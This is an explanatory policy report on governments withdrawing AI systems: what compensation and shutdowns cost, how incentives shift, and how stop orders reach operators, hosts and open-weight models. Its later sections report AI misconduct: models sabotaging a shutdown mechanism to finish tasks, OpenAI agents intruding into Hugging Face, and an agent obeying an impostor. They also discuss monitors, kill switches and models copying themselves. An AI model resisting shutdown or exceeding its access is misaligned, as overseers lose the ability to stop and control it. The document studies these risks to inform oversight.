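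Owners who waited risked receiving a smaller payment or none. The maximum bid fell from €165,000 per megawatt in the first auction to €89,000 in the last, and from 2024 the regulator could order plants to close without payment if too few had volunteered.

The first auction closed on 1 September 2020. Three months later, the regulator announced eleven winning bids for about 4,800 megawatts of capacity, at a total cost of €317 million. The average price was about €66,000 per megawatt, well below the maximum. The winners had to stop selling coal power from 1 January 2021.

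One of the winners was Vattenfall's Moorburg plant in Hamburg, which had opened only in 2015 and cost about €3 billion. No winning bid was higher than €150,000 per megawatt, so Vattenfall received at most €240 million for the plant's 1,600 megawatts. It would have received far more under a formula based on unrecovered cost. Vattenfall accepted so little because it expected the plant to lose money, which an auditor would have struggled to prove.

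Germany negotiated with its large lignite companies instead, because there were too few of them for an auction. It promised RWE €2.6 billion and LEAG up to €1.75 billion. The European Commission had to check that these sums were not unlawful subsidies, and it approved RWE's only in December 2023, more than three years after the law passed.

An auction could reduce the number of AI systems if it did not matter which ones closed. For example, a government that wanted to limit the electricity used by data centres could pay whichever owners would close for the least money. An auction would not work if officials were worried about a particular model, because its owner would be the only bidder and could ask for the maximum price. The government may also pay for closures that would have happened anyway, because auctions tend to attract companies that were about to close.

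Closing a plant did not always end its use. Uniper's plant at Heyden won a payment in the first auction, but the grid operator needed it in reserve. It returned to the market in August 2022, after Russia cut gas supplies to Europe. An AI buy-out might need a similar provision to keep a closed model available as a fallback.

### Removing Huawei and ZTE

In 2020 the US government decided that network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened national security. Many small rural carriers had bought it because it was cheap. Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to reimburse carriers with up to ten million customers for removing, destroying and replacing the equipment. The FCC published a catalogue of typical costs so it could check claims without investigating every radio mast individually.

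Congress provided $1.9 billion. Carriers asked for about $5.6 billion, and in July 2022 the FCC accepted costs of $4.98 billion, leaving a shortfall of $3.08 billion. The FCC could offer the smallest carriers, which had priority, only about 39.5% of their approved costs.

Carriers normally had a year to finish the work after receiving their first payment. Many could not afford to, and the FCC repeatedly extended their deadlines. Its chairwoman warned Congress that some rural networks might have to shut down. In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow $3.08 billion to cover the shortfall, to be repaid from a later auction of radio frequencies. Much of the suspect equipment had stayed in service during the nearly five years since the original law.

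The programme paid Huawei's and ZTE's customers, but not the companies themselves. A similar programme for AI would help the hospital replace its triage assistant and pay for staff training. Replacing software could be quicker because engineers wouldn't have to work on radio masts, but the hospital would still have to test the new assistant on its own patients. Congress made the mistake of fixing the budget before it knew what replacement would cost. A government could avoid this by asking hospitals for estimates first and ordering them to stop using the system only once it had the money, if the danger allowed the delay.

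### When the supplier can withdraw

The state also depends on AI companies that may want to stop serving it, which gives them what *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) calls "withdrawal leverage". A supplier can suspend access, narrow it or raise the price, and once an army has built its work around one model, even the possibility of such a move strengthens the supplier's position.

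GSA tried to limit this power through contracts. On 6 March 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, it published a draft clause for AI sold through its contracts. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* reports that a company would have had to give the government an "irrevocable" licence to use its system for "any lawful Government purpose". The clause would have overridden the company's usual terms of service and barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the company's own policies. It would also have let the government suspend the system if it failed tests that the company was not allowed to see.

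Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) quotes wording that limits the licence to the duration of the contract. The licence would have stopped a company from withdrawing partway through, but not from declining to sign again. If the company had turned off a hosted model during the contract, the government would have had a strong claim for breach of contract but no working system.

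After objections from industry, GSA published a much narrower draft on 17 June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the government could use a model only for the purposes in the contract, and the company would not have to hand over its weights or source code. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but called some of the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. GSA has not committed to a final rule, and its *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) describes the draft as a way to gather comments before the agency decides what to do.

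Both drafts could also require the company to pay the government. If an agency ended a contract because a model broke the administration's rules against ideological bias, the company would owe the reasonable cost of removing the model. The March draft gave the company no chance to fix the problem first, but the June draft requires written notice, an explanation and time for repairs. These safeguards matter because bias is much easier to allege than a missed delivery, and an agency that had only changed its mind could claim a breach and collect money instead of paying it.

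Wei and Shu prefer to make each model replaceable. The government would run its own software between the models and their users to choose which model receives a task, convert the answers into a common format, apply the government's own limits and keep the records. If a supplier left, the government could connect another model, or fall back on a reduced service, without rebuilding everything else. They suggest that buyers ask whether the work could continue if one supplier withdrew.

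The argument is conceptual and includes no test of how well a replacement would perform. Two models can return answers in the same format and still make different mistakes, so a hospital would have to keep testing a backup model that it might never use. But this preparation would make it cheaper for a government to withdraw a model, because its users would already have a replacement.

In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) suggests that governments use open-weight models, because a vendor cannot take back weights that the government already holds. But the government can't take published weights back from anyone else either. A government that wants to secure its own access and keep its right to withdraw the model could pay a company to place a copy of an unpublished model on government machines. It would have to agree on the terms before it depends on the model, while it can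 still buy from another company.

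## What withdrawal would cost

When an AI system is withdrawn, the operator can lose sales, and customers and the public can lose the use of the system. The government may also pay compensation from the public budget. Adding the three together overstates the country's total loss.

Suppose that closing the hospital triage assistant costs the vendor $10 million in lost profit and the hospitals that use it $6 million in extra staff time and retraining. The country is $16 million worse off. If the government then pays the vendor $10 million in compensation, it transfers the vendor's loss to taxpayers, but the total is still $16 million. Adding the payment to the other two figures would give $26 million and count the vendor's loss twice.

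The transfer itself has a small cost, because taxes discourage some work and investment. If each dollar of tax costs the economy an extra 20 cents, the payment adds $2 million to the total. Legal and accounting fees add a little more.

The operator's lost sales also overstate the cost to the country. If the hospitals switch to a rival's assistant, the rival gains some of the sales the operator loses.

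### From nineteen days to a whole company

Anthropic's revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) passed $47 billion in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*. Nineteen days at that rate comes to about $2.4 billion. The company's accounts show revenue of $11.6 billion for the June quarter (Ehsan 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*), which is also about $2.4 billion for every 19 days.

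The June order must have cost Anthropic much less than this, because its other models stayed available. Subscribers could use Fable 5 at no extra charge until 22 June, so for the first ten days Anthropic mainly lost fees from customers who paid by usage. Many of them could switch to Opus 4.8. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) lists the price of Opus 4.8 as $25 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one), half the price of Fable 5. If Fable 5 would have earned 20% of Anthropic's revenue (an invented share) and customers moved all of that work to Opus 4.8, Anthropic would have lost about $250 million.

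A complete shutdown of the same length would cost more now. Anthropic's annualized run rate had reached about $81 billion by 31 October, or $4.2 billion for 19 days. This figure is probably a little high, because Anthropic calculates the run rate by multiplying 28 days of usage fees by 13 and one month of subscriptions by 12, so a single busy month raises the estimate for the whole year. Actual revenue in the September quarter was $17.0 billion, or $3.5 billion for 19 days.

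Anthropic would save little by not running its models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments for the year from October at $70.7 billion, nearly all for computing, and the company must pay for some of that capacity even if it does not use it.

If the government had banned Fable 5 permanently, Anthropic's losses would have shrunk once it had a successor to sell. According to Forkast (2026), Anthropic announced Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 81 days after the order. Under the same invented assumptions, a permanent ban would have cost Anthropic about $1 billion if the government had allowed the successor.

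A ban on every model as capable as Fable 5 would also rule out its successors. Investors have already paid for the profits they expect from those models, so a year of lost revenue would understate the loss. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* put Anthropic's market value at roughly $1.63 trillion on 3 December, about 20 times its revenue run rate.

| What the government withdraws | Lost revenue | Lost market value |
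|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 for 19 days | About $250 million, and at most $2.4 billion | Little, unless investors expect another order |
| Fable 5 permanently | About $1 billion before its successor | Little, if the successor is lawful |
| Every model of its class | About $8 billion a year | About $160 billion |
| The whole company | About $81 billion a year | Up to $1.63 trillion |

The first three rows assume that the withdrawn models earn 20% of revenue and that customers keep half of that spending with Anthropic. The third row also assumes that investors value every dollar of revenue equally. They probably value revenue from the most advanced models more highly, which would make $160 billion too low. The figure could be too high if the ban covered every company, because Anthropic's customers would then have no better model to leave for. In that case, customers would bear more of the loss.

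The last row is an unreliable guide to compensation. At their lowest price on 25 November, eight days earlier, the same shares were worth about $985 billion. The market value also includes money that a shutdown would not destroy. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June.

Closing Anthropic would also hurt its cloud providers. It has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of $252 billion for cloud computing "regardless of actual usage". If Anthropic ran out of money, those companies would lose the payments but could rent the machines to other customers, so the loss to the country would be much smaller than the unpaid bills.

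An order can also lower a company's value by making future orders seem more likely. After the June order, FutureSearch, a forecasting company, left its forecast of Anthropic's revenue for May 2027 at $93 billion a year. But it lowered the bottom of its range for Anthropic's market value from $750 billion to $627 billion, and raised it to only about $720 billion after the government lifted the controls. This is one forecaster's judgment, and the middle of its range rose slightly for unrelated reasons. Still, the fear of future orders plausibly did more damage than 19 days of lost sales.

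Anthropic similarly warned in its share prospectus that measures like the June order could cause "significant reputational harm" among its non-government customers. Losing government agencies as customers would cost it little, since they provide less than 1% of its revenue, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO*. Its total revenue still rose 47% between the June and September quarters.

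### What users lose

On the evening of the order, new conversations in Anthropic's products switched to Opus 4.8 or the user's default model, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). Existing Fable 5 conversations ended with an error, and requests for Fable 5 from other companies' software failed. If the triage vendor's software had specified Fable 5, it would have stopped working until an engineer chose another model. The vendor would then have had to check that the replacement ranked patients safely.

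Anthropic offered partial refunds to people who had bought or upgraded a subscription between 9 and 14 June. VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic* reports that some American customers had received nothing, while Europeans had more success because EU law gives them 14 days to cancel. Refunds do not compensate customers for work they have to redo.

It is much harder to say what all users lost. Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* (2026) quotes Anthropic describing Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that is the number who could use the model, not the number who depended on it. Maldonado writes that British lawmakers had noted its use by hospitals, companies and researchers, without giving numbers or describing any harm. The law firm Steptoe warns that a team that has standardised on one model could lose it indefinitely. That is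 a good reason to worry about later shutdowns, but Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few organisations could have built much around it.

Some losses may have fallen on people who never used the model. Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, reports the argument that the order took a tool from defenders while the Chinese company Zhipu AI filled the gap with its own model, GLM-5.2. If defenders found fewer software flaws during those weeks, everyone who relied on that software was less safe. Putting a price on this would require estimating which flaws defenders missed and what attackers did with them.

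Ordinary outages are an imperfect comparison for withdrawal. On 10 June 2025, an update to OpenAI's servers disrupted ChatGPT for much of the day, but users could expect it back soon and had little reason to switch. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024 did far more damage, crashing about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated that the failure cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion, including about $1.9 billion in healthcare. Withdrawing a model would not crash a hospital's computers, so it should cost less per day, but the disruption could last much longer.

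Whether a hospital should replace its triage assistant depends on how long the stop will last. Suppose the assistant saves three minutes of a nurse's time on each of 250 patients a day, and an hour of nursing costs $60. Working without it costs $750 a day, or about $14,000 over 19 days. If testing and installing a replacement costs $50,000, the hospital should switch only if it expects the stop to last more than about 67 days. These figures are invented, and they leave out the harm to patients whom overworked nurses rank wrongly, which could matter far more than staff time.

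Actual figures for the cost of switching would have to come from customers. Anthropic's largest customers would be a good place to start. About 250 of them each spent at least $10 million in the year to September. newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές* reports that five customers provided a quarter of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A survey of these companies would cover much of the spending but would miss small hospitals and schools that can't afford a second supplier.

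The risk of a shutdown also burdens users, even if no shutdown happens. Maldonado expects careful buyers to divide their work among several suppliers and to hesitate before using American models for critical work, which she calls a "tax on productivity". The government's power is only one reason for such precautions. Chamberlain Hrdlicka's *The Off Switch* (2026) advises organisations to have a substitute ready partly because AI companies themselves retire models and change their prices.

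### How compensation changes investment

The promise of compensation affects which systems companies build. In *The Taking of Land: When Should Compensation Be Paid?* (1984), Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro showed that landowners may build too much if the government promises to pay for any property it takes, because they no longer have to consider the chance that the government will need the land.

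Suppose an AI project costs 100 and returns 120 unless the government withdraws it, and there is a 20% chance that the government will have good reason to do so. Without compensation, the company's expected return is 80% of 120, or 96, so it does not build the project. This is the right decision for the country too, which would spend 100 to get 96 on average.

If the government refunds the project's cost of 100 after a withdrawal, which has a 20% chance of happening, the company's expected return rises by 20 to 116, and it goes ahead. On average the company gains 16 and taxpayers lose 20, so the country is worse off by 4.

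A refund can also discourage safety spending. Suppose the company could spend another 5 on safeguards that halve the chance of withdrawal. The table shows what the project would be worth after subtracting the 5 for safeguards but not the original 100.

| | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of withdrawal | 20% | 10% |
| Value to the country | 96 | 103 |
| Value to the company with no compensation | 96 | 103 |
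| Value to the company with a refund | 116 | 113 |

Without compensation, the company buys the safeguards and the project becomes worth building. With a refund, it makes more money by leaving them out.

The declining payment schedule for policy changes would avoid part of this problem, because a company could not raise its payment by spending more. But the schedule could still attract projects that should not exist. In this example, any fixed payment above 20 makes the project without safeguards profitable.

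The case against compensation is weaker if customers gain more from the project than they pay for it. If hospitals received an extra benefit of 10, the project without safeguards would be worth 104 to the country but still only 96 to the company, so the company would not build it. Compensation could then get a useful project built, although a direct subsidy would do so without rewarding the company for being shut down.

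### When withdrawal costs the government nothing

The example assumes that the government withdraws a system only when it should. If officials make mistakes, the company may abandon a good project because of those mistakes rather than any danger in the technology. Fortune (2026) suggested after the June order that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model. The order does not seem to have stopped releases for long, since OpenAI released its Astra model by the autumn and Anthropic announced Fable 5.1 two months after the controls ended. It is harder to tell whether investors turned down smaller companies that could not survive a shutdown.

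A government that pays no compensation may also withdraw systems too readily. Economists use the term "fiscal illusion" for officials' tendency to ignore costs that don't appear in their budget. Suppose a shutdown would prevent $30 million of harm but cost the operator $80 million and its customers $10 million. It would do more harm than good, but officials who pay for none of the losses might order it anyway. Making the government compensate the operator would give them a reason not to.

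Compensating only the operator would not fully correct the problem. If the shutdown prevented 85 of harm, the government could pay the operator 80 and consider itself 5 better off, but the country would be 5 worse off because the customers would still lose 10.

Officials also don't pay compensation with their own money. In *Making Government Pay* (2000), the legal scholar Daryl Levinson argued that governments respond to political consequences and not directly to financial costs, so compensation may deter them less than economists expect. In the United States, the Judgment Fund weakens the deterrent further by paying in place of the agency that caused the loss.

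Thomas Miceli and Kathleen Segerson proposed a rule to address both problems in *Regulatory Takings* (1994). Under one version, the government pays full compensation only if it should not have acted. A company with a dangerous product then can't count on being compensated, and a government that acts without good reason has to pay in full.

A court applying this rule to an emergency shutdown should judge officials by what they could reasonably have known at the time. Otherwise officials might hesitate when the danger is real.

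### Who could pay

Taxpayers are the obvious people to charge when the public changes its mind about a safe product, and they could easily afford to compensate the triage vendor. Buying out a whole frontier company would cost far more. Anthropic's market value of $1.63 trillion is almost a quarter of the roughly $7 trillion the US federal government spends in a year.

An industry levy would shift the cost to AI companies and, through higher prices, to their customers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* puts OpenAI's annual revenue run rate near $50 billion. A levy of 1% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue would raise about $1.3 billion a year. In two years it would cover even the highest estimate of Anthropic's loss in June, but it would take more than 1,200 years to raise an amount equal to Anthropic's market value.

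A levy would be more useful for compensating users. The United States has used a tax on oil to finance a fund that pays for spills when the responsible company does not. A similar AI fund could help a hospital whose vendor had gone bankrupt after a shutdown. If every company paid the same rate, however, careful companies would subsidise careless ones.

Insurers could charge careless companies more. In the example of the project that costs 100, a fair premium for a refund would be 20 without safeguards and 10 with them. After paying the premium, the company would again value the project at 96 or 103, so it would make the same decisions as without compensation. Insurance would protect the company from a sudden loss without encouraging the wasteful project.

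Insurers would find it hard to set a premium because they have very few AI shutdowns to learn from, whereas they can estimate the risk of a warehouse fire from thousands of earlier fires. A single order could also produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day. Ordinary business policies often exclude losses caused by government orders, but insurers do cover some risks of this kind. Investors can buy political-risk insurance against expropriation abroad, for instance from an agency of the World Bank.

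An operator's bond is money, or a bank's guarantee, that the operator must provide before it starts operating. It cannot compensate the operator, since the operator supplies the money, but it can pay for customers to move to another system. American coal companies have to guarantee that they will restore the land they mine. Some states let large companies give only their own promise to pay, and several of those companies then went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. An AI regulator should therefore insist on cash or an outside guarantor.

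Anthropic could provide a bond of several billion dollars from its cash, but a much smaller one could keep the triage vendor out of the market. The regulator could base the amount on customers' cost of replacing the system. A vendor with a tested substitute ready would then need only a small bond, and the hospitals it serves would lose less in a shutdown.

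## How fast and how far a shutdown order reaches

Whether a shutdown prevents harm depends on how soon the system stops and how many copies keep running elsewhere. In June 2026, Anthropic took two models offline within five hours of receiving an order. A month later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and nobody worked out whose agents they were until a week after the intrusion ended.

### Six stages of a stop

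Somebody must first notice the danger (detection) and find out whose system is causing it (attribution). An official then decides to act, the order reaches the operator, and the operator stops the system. Finally, hospitals and other services that relied on the system must switch to something else.

| Stage | What a law can do | What depends on engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Require monitoring and prompt reports | Whether the monitoring catches the danger |
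| Attribution | Require hosts and operators to keep records of their customers | Whether the records link an action to a customer |
| Decision | Name the official and the evidence needed, or set automatic limits in advance | Whether tests can produce that evidence quickly |
| Delivery | Require each operator to have a contact who answers day and night | A channel that proves an order is genuine |
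| Compliance | Set deadlines and penalties, and require a working switch | How quickly the switch works, and on how many machines |
| Safe transition | Require a tested fallback | Whether the fallback can do the work |

Law can save the most time by speeding up the decision to issue an order and the delivery of that order. In the Fable 5 case, the decision took about a day, much longer than compliance, and Anthropic let a 90-minute deadline pass before the binding order arrived.

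A law can also set the conditions for a shutdown before an emergency. Chemical plants shut down automatically when a sensor reading crosses a preset limit. An AI law could similarly require an operator's software to disconnect an agent that tries to enter a network it has no permission to use. In one experiment that Perez cites, a monitor flagged about 95% of AI agents' violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. An agent may take those steps in seconds, so software could act on the warning in time, but an official who has to consult two colleagues could not. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that conventional enforcement will work against agents that operate at superhuman speed and scale.

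Alarms don't help if people misread them. In 2014, operators at a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, blamed high-pressure alarms on a familiar fault while toxic gas was escaping, and four workers died.

Shutdown orders that can be delivered quickly must also be hard to fake. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. An operator that cut off hospitals because of a forged email would make the same mistake, so officials and operators should agree beforehand on how to confirm an order.

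### A week with nobody to order

According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI's agents were active inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. By the time it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, Hugging Face had informed law enforcement and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the company still did not know which AI model was responsible for them.

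OpenAI did not know either. As a Hugging Face customer, it asked on 16 or 17 July (accounts differ) whether the breach had affected its own data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that an internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert on 19 July. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found during its investigation. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison), Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI publicly took responsibility on 21 July.

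A shutdown order must go to someone who can stop the system. Until 20 July, the government had no reason to send one to OpenAI. Hugging Face could not tell whether the intruder was using a hosted model or an open-weight one. Ordering every large AI company to stop its models would have cut off hospitals across the country from those models without stopping an open-weight one. A rule requiring companies to report incidents within 24 hours of discovery would not have helped, because OpenAI's first alert came six days after the intrusion ended.

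Courts can issue orders against unknown people, but an identifiable person or company has to carry them out. In 2010 Microsoft sued 27 unnamed defendants over Waledac, a network of hijacked computers. A federal judge in Virginia ordered the company that runs the .com registry to disconnect 277 web addresses the network relied on. A similar order against an AI agent would have to go to a host or another company whose services it used.

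Better records could shorten the search. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that cloud companies verify large customers and log their activity under unique identities. The proposal is mainly about training, which involves a few large customers and long jobs. Tracing a running model is harder because, as *Beyond Training* (2026) points out, hosts handle huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by software.

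Even a complete log may not identify who is legally responsible for an agent's actions. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) note that current technical protocols can show that an agent exists and had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a register that would link every agent to a person or company, using a system they designed. The register would work well for agents that a hospital lets into its systems, since the hospital could refuse unregistered ones, but it would be less useful against an agent that breaks in.

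In July, better monitoring at OpenAI would probably have saved the most time. The company conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that it had tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. If such lawsuits succeed, companies will have more reason to monitor their agents closely.

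### What has stopped harmful systems

Perez's incident study uses the AI Incident Database, a non-profit's public catalogue. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. Perez used 80 to develop his coding rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. After he excluded cases in which AI was incidental to the harm, 1,213 remained.

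In 972 of the cases, about 80%, nothing interrupted the system while it was causing harm. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete did not count as an interruption. For example, a shopping mall in Silicon Valley took its security robots off patrol within days of one colliding with a small child, but that robot had carried on once its path was clear.

The other 241 incidents involved a stop. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76, agencies ordered a stop in 58, and courts ordered one in 41. Agencies and courts together accounted for about two-fifths of the stops. Platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34 incidents. A technical cutoff inside the system, a literal kill switch, worked in 32, making it the least common method.

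Perez also asked what could have stopped the 972 systems that kept running. In 340 cases, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either the legal authority (506 cases) or the technology (126 cases) was missing. But for agentic systems, which act over many steps with little supervision, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases.

This suggests that new legal powers would do more about fraud and deepfakes than about robots or autonomous agents. But the evidence on software agents is very thin. The 30 cases of missing technology included 15 vehicles, eight robots and only six software agents, and the data end before the Hugging Face incident.

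The figure of 506 also depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez treated deepfakes and similar content that spreads through platforms as a legal gap, although he accepts that platforms cannot reliably screen such content before it appears. Treating that limitation as a technical problem would reclassify many cases. Perez did not measure how often the two models agreed on whether a case was legal or technical. He rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five.

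The finding that nothing stopped the system in most incidents is more reliable. The models agreed on what had stopped the system, if anything, in about 80% of cases, and resolving the disputed cases the other way would raise the no-stop share to 86%. But the finding covers only reported incidents, so it probably misses cases where an engineer quietly disconnects a faulty agent before it hurts anyone.

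### From an escalator to a group of agents

Perez distinguishes four types of stop, which he illustrates with an escalator, a chemical plant, a railway and AI agents.

People may not press an escalator's stop button even when they can see that someone is trapped and anyone can press it. In February 2026, riders at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, walked past a trapped man for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped the escalator. He later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes.

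Shutting down a chemical plant requires trained operators and a fixed sequence, because suddenly cutting the power can cause an explosion. On a railway, stopping one train affects the others on the line, so staff have to coordinate. If a passenger on a modern British train pulls the alarm between stations, the driver can continue to the next platform, where people can get off safely.

AI agents can present all these difficulties at once. An agent may run on one company's model, in another company's data centre, with access to accounts at several more. Each company can stop only part of the activity.

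An agent may also work around an attempt to stop it. Perez cites an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when told to allow the shutdown. The tests were artificial, and companies have since replaced the models. In a benchmark of more realistic tasks, the comparable rate was about 16%. Only two of Perez's 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped.

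Such cases are rare, but an operator should still put the switch in ordinary software or hardware that the agent cannot change, rather than rely on the agent's cooperation. In September 2026, NVIDIA announced a product of this kind that runs on separate hardware and can quarantine an agent if it tries to leave its test environment.

### What an order can reach

| What is running | Whom a government can order, and to do what | What keeps running |
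|---|---|---|
| A hosted model | The operator, to stop serving it | The operator's other models, and tasks the model has already started elsewhere |
| Copies on several clouds | The operator, to stop them all, or each host, to stop its own | Copies at any host that has not acted |
| A product built on a model | The vendor, to close it, or the model company, to cut the vendor off | Other products, or the same product on a new model |
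| An agent with credentials | The operator, to stop the agent, and each service, to revoke its access | Scheduled tasks, and accounts that nobody has found |
| A model on a foreign host | Domestic internet providers, to block it | The model abroad, including for users who get round the block |
| A stolen copy | Anyone caught running or hosting it | Every copy that nobody has found |
| An open-weight model | The developer and download sites, to remove it, and known users, to stop | Copies that people have already downloaded |

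An order to the operator is usually the quickest way to stop a hosted model everywhere, but the operator does not always control every copy. Anthropic cannot reach the Pentagon's copies of Claude, for example, so an order to stop those would have to go to the Pentagon. A government that went through hosts instead would have to send an order to each one, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft can all offer the same model.

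For a product like the triage assistant, the right target for a shutdown order depends on the fault. If the underlying model helps people attack computer networks, the model company should shut it down, and the vendor can move the assistant to another model. If the vendor's own instructions make the assistant rank chest pain too low, cutting off the model would achieve little, because the vendor could switch to another one and repeat the mistake.

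### Revoking an agent's access

A model by itself produces only text. Ordinary software turns that text into actions, using credentials such as passwords and digital keys. Revoking the credentials therefore stops the actions, whatever the model produces next.

Suppose a hospital gives an agent access keys for its email, patient records and medicine supplier. If the model company stops the model, the agent makes no new decisions. But the supplier may still deliver medicine the agent ordered that morning, and anyone who has copied the keys can still use them. The hospital has to cancel the purchase, and the three services have to revoke the keys. If the hospital kept a list of the access it granted, it is the best place to start.

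This kind of stop is possible without knowing who operates the agent. Hugging Face revoked the intruder's credentials a week before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. A government could likewise order the owners of threatened systems to revoke compromised credentials while investigators look for the operator, though the agents could still attack someone else in the meantime.

### Orders to hosts

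If the operator refuses to act, or nobody knows who it is, officials can turn to the company hosting the system. Some researchers want hosts to provide security, keep records, and verify and enforce compliance with AI rules. Perez proposes a public emergency power over AI infrastructure and a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agentic system at every point where that is possible.

A host can switch off the machines a customer rents without knowing what they do, but finding the right customer is harder. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) explains that when customers rent hardware to run their own models, checking the content of their work might require advances in confidential computing, which keeps data hidden from the owner of the machine. A host could instead look for unusual patterns of computing, but misuse might not stand out. An order should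 name an account or a set of machines, because a host told only to "stop the dangerous model" might not know which customer to cut off.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a customer refused by one provider can spread its computing across several others or across countries. Officials would therefore need to order the main hosts to act at the same time and refuse to open new accounts for the customer. They should also check what else the account runs, because switching off a hospital's account could take down its patient records along with the AI agent.

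### Foreign hosts, stolen copies and open weights

An American order can bind an American cloud company even if the machines are abroad, though local law may forbid the company to comply. Courts disagree about how far such orders should extend. Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order that made Google remove search results worldwide, while the EU's Court of Justice declined to require worldwide removal in a privacy case. Both courts had power over Google, but a foreign host with no staff, property or customers in the country can ignore an order. The government can then block the service at home, as Indonesia and Malaysia did with Grok, or use sanctions, which Maldonado suggests for models outside American jurisdiction.

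A stolen copy is harder to stop, because the thief has no reason to reveal it. Even when a government knows who has a model, it may struggle to confirm that the model has been deleted. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete face-recognition models built with improperly obtained data. The commission relied on the company's sworn statement, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company has kept a copy.

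For now, investigators may still be able to find a system through its host, since running a frontier model usually takes many specialised chips. That could change. Blycha and colleagues cite an October 2026 Anthropic post warning that AI models may be capable of copying themselves without access to a data centre. If models can run on scattered ordinary machines, officials will have to find far more owners and issue orders to them.

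Removing an open-weight model's download page mainly slows its spread. An American law on intimate images gives platforms 48 hours to remove an image after a valid request and requires them to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Lawmakers could place a similar duty on sites that distribute model weights. But a user can alter a model slightly so that it no longer matches the original, and the duty would not affect copies on private machines.

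Hospitals and banks generally obey the law, so they would comply with an order against an open-weight model, but criminals could keep using it. The order could therefore stop most useful work while leaving much of the danger in place. Maldonado concludes that the best time to intervene is before the model is published. Her argument is strong for the most dangerous models, but intervening then gives officials only one chance to judge a risk that researchers may discover months later.

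### Stopping without causing harm

A sudden shutdown can be dangerous even when the decision to shut down is right. In July 2013, a locomotive caught fire on a crude oil train parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Firefighters shut the engine down, as railway instructions directed. But the engine also kept the air brakes pressurized, and the crew had not set enough hand brakes to hold the train without them. The pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died.

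An AI agent that controls a power network could pose a similar problem if engineers depend on it for readings as well as commands. The operator could immediately stop the agent from issuing commands, hand control to the engineers, and keep its readings available until they have their own. This staged shutdown removes the main danger while the engineers can still monitor the network. It would be a poor choice if the agent was falsifying the readings or could regain control in the meantime.

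When a court stops work because of an imminent danger, American workplace law requires the court to let the people needed for a safe and orderly shutdown keep working. An order to shut down an AI system could similarly state which functions must stop immediately, which may continue, and for how long.

The hospital could stop its triage assistant in stages too. Staff would stop adding new patients, print the current list, have a nurse check the ranking, and then disconnect the software. If the assistant was ranking patients dangerously, staff would have to disconnect it at once and reassess everyone in the waiting room.

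A tested fallback makes that sudden stop much safer, but it has to be independent of the system it replaces. A second assistant that rents the same model would fail at the same moment, which is one reason Perez recommends fallbacks that do not use AI. If nurses worked one shift a month without the assistant, they would stay in practice, and the hospital would find out how many staff it needs when the assistant is unavailable.

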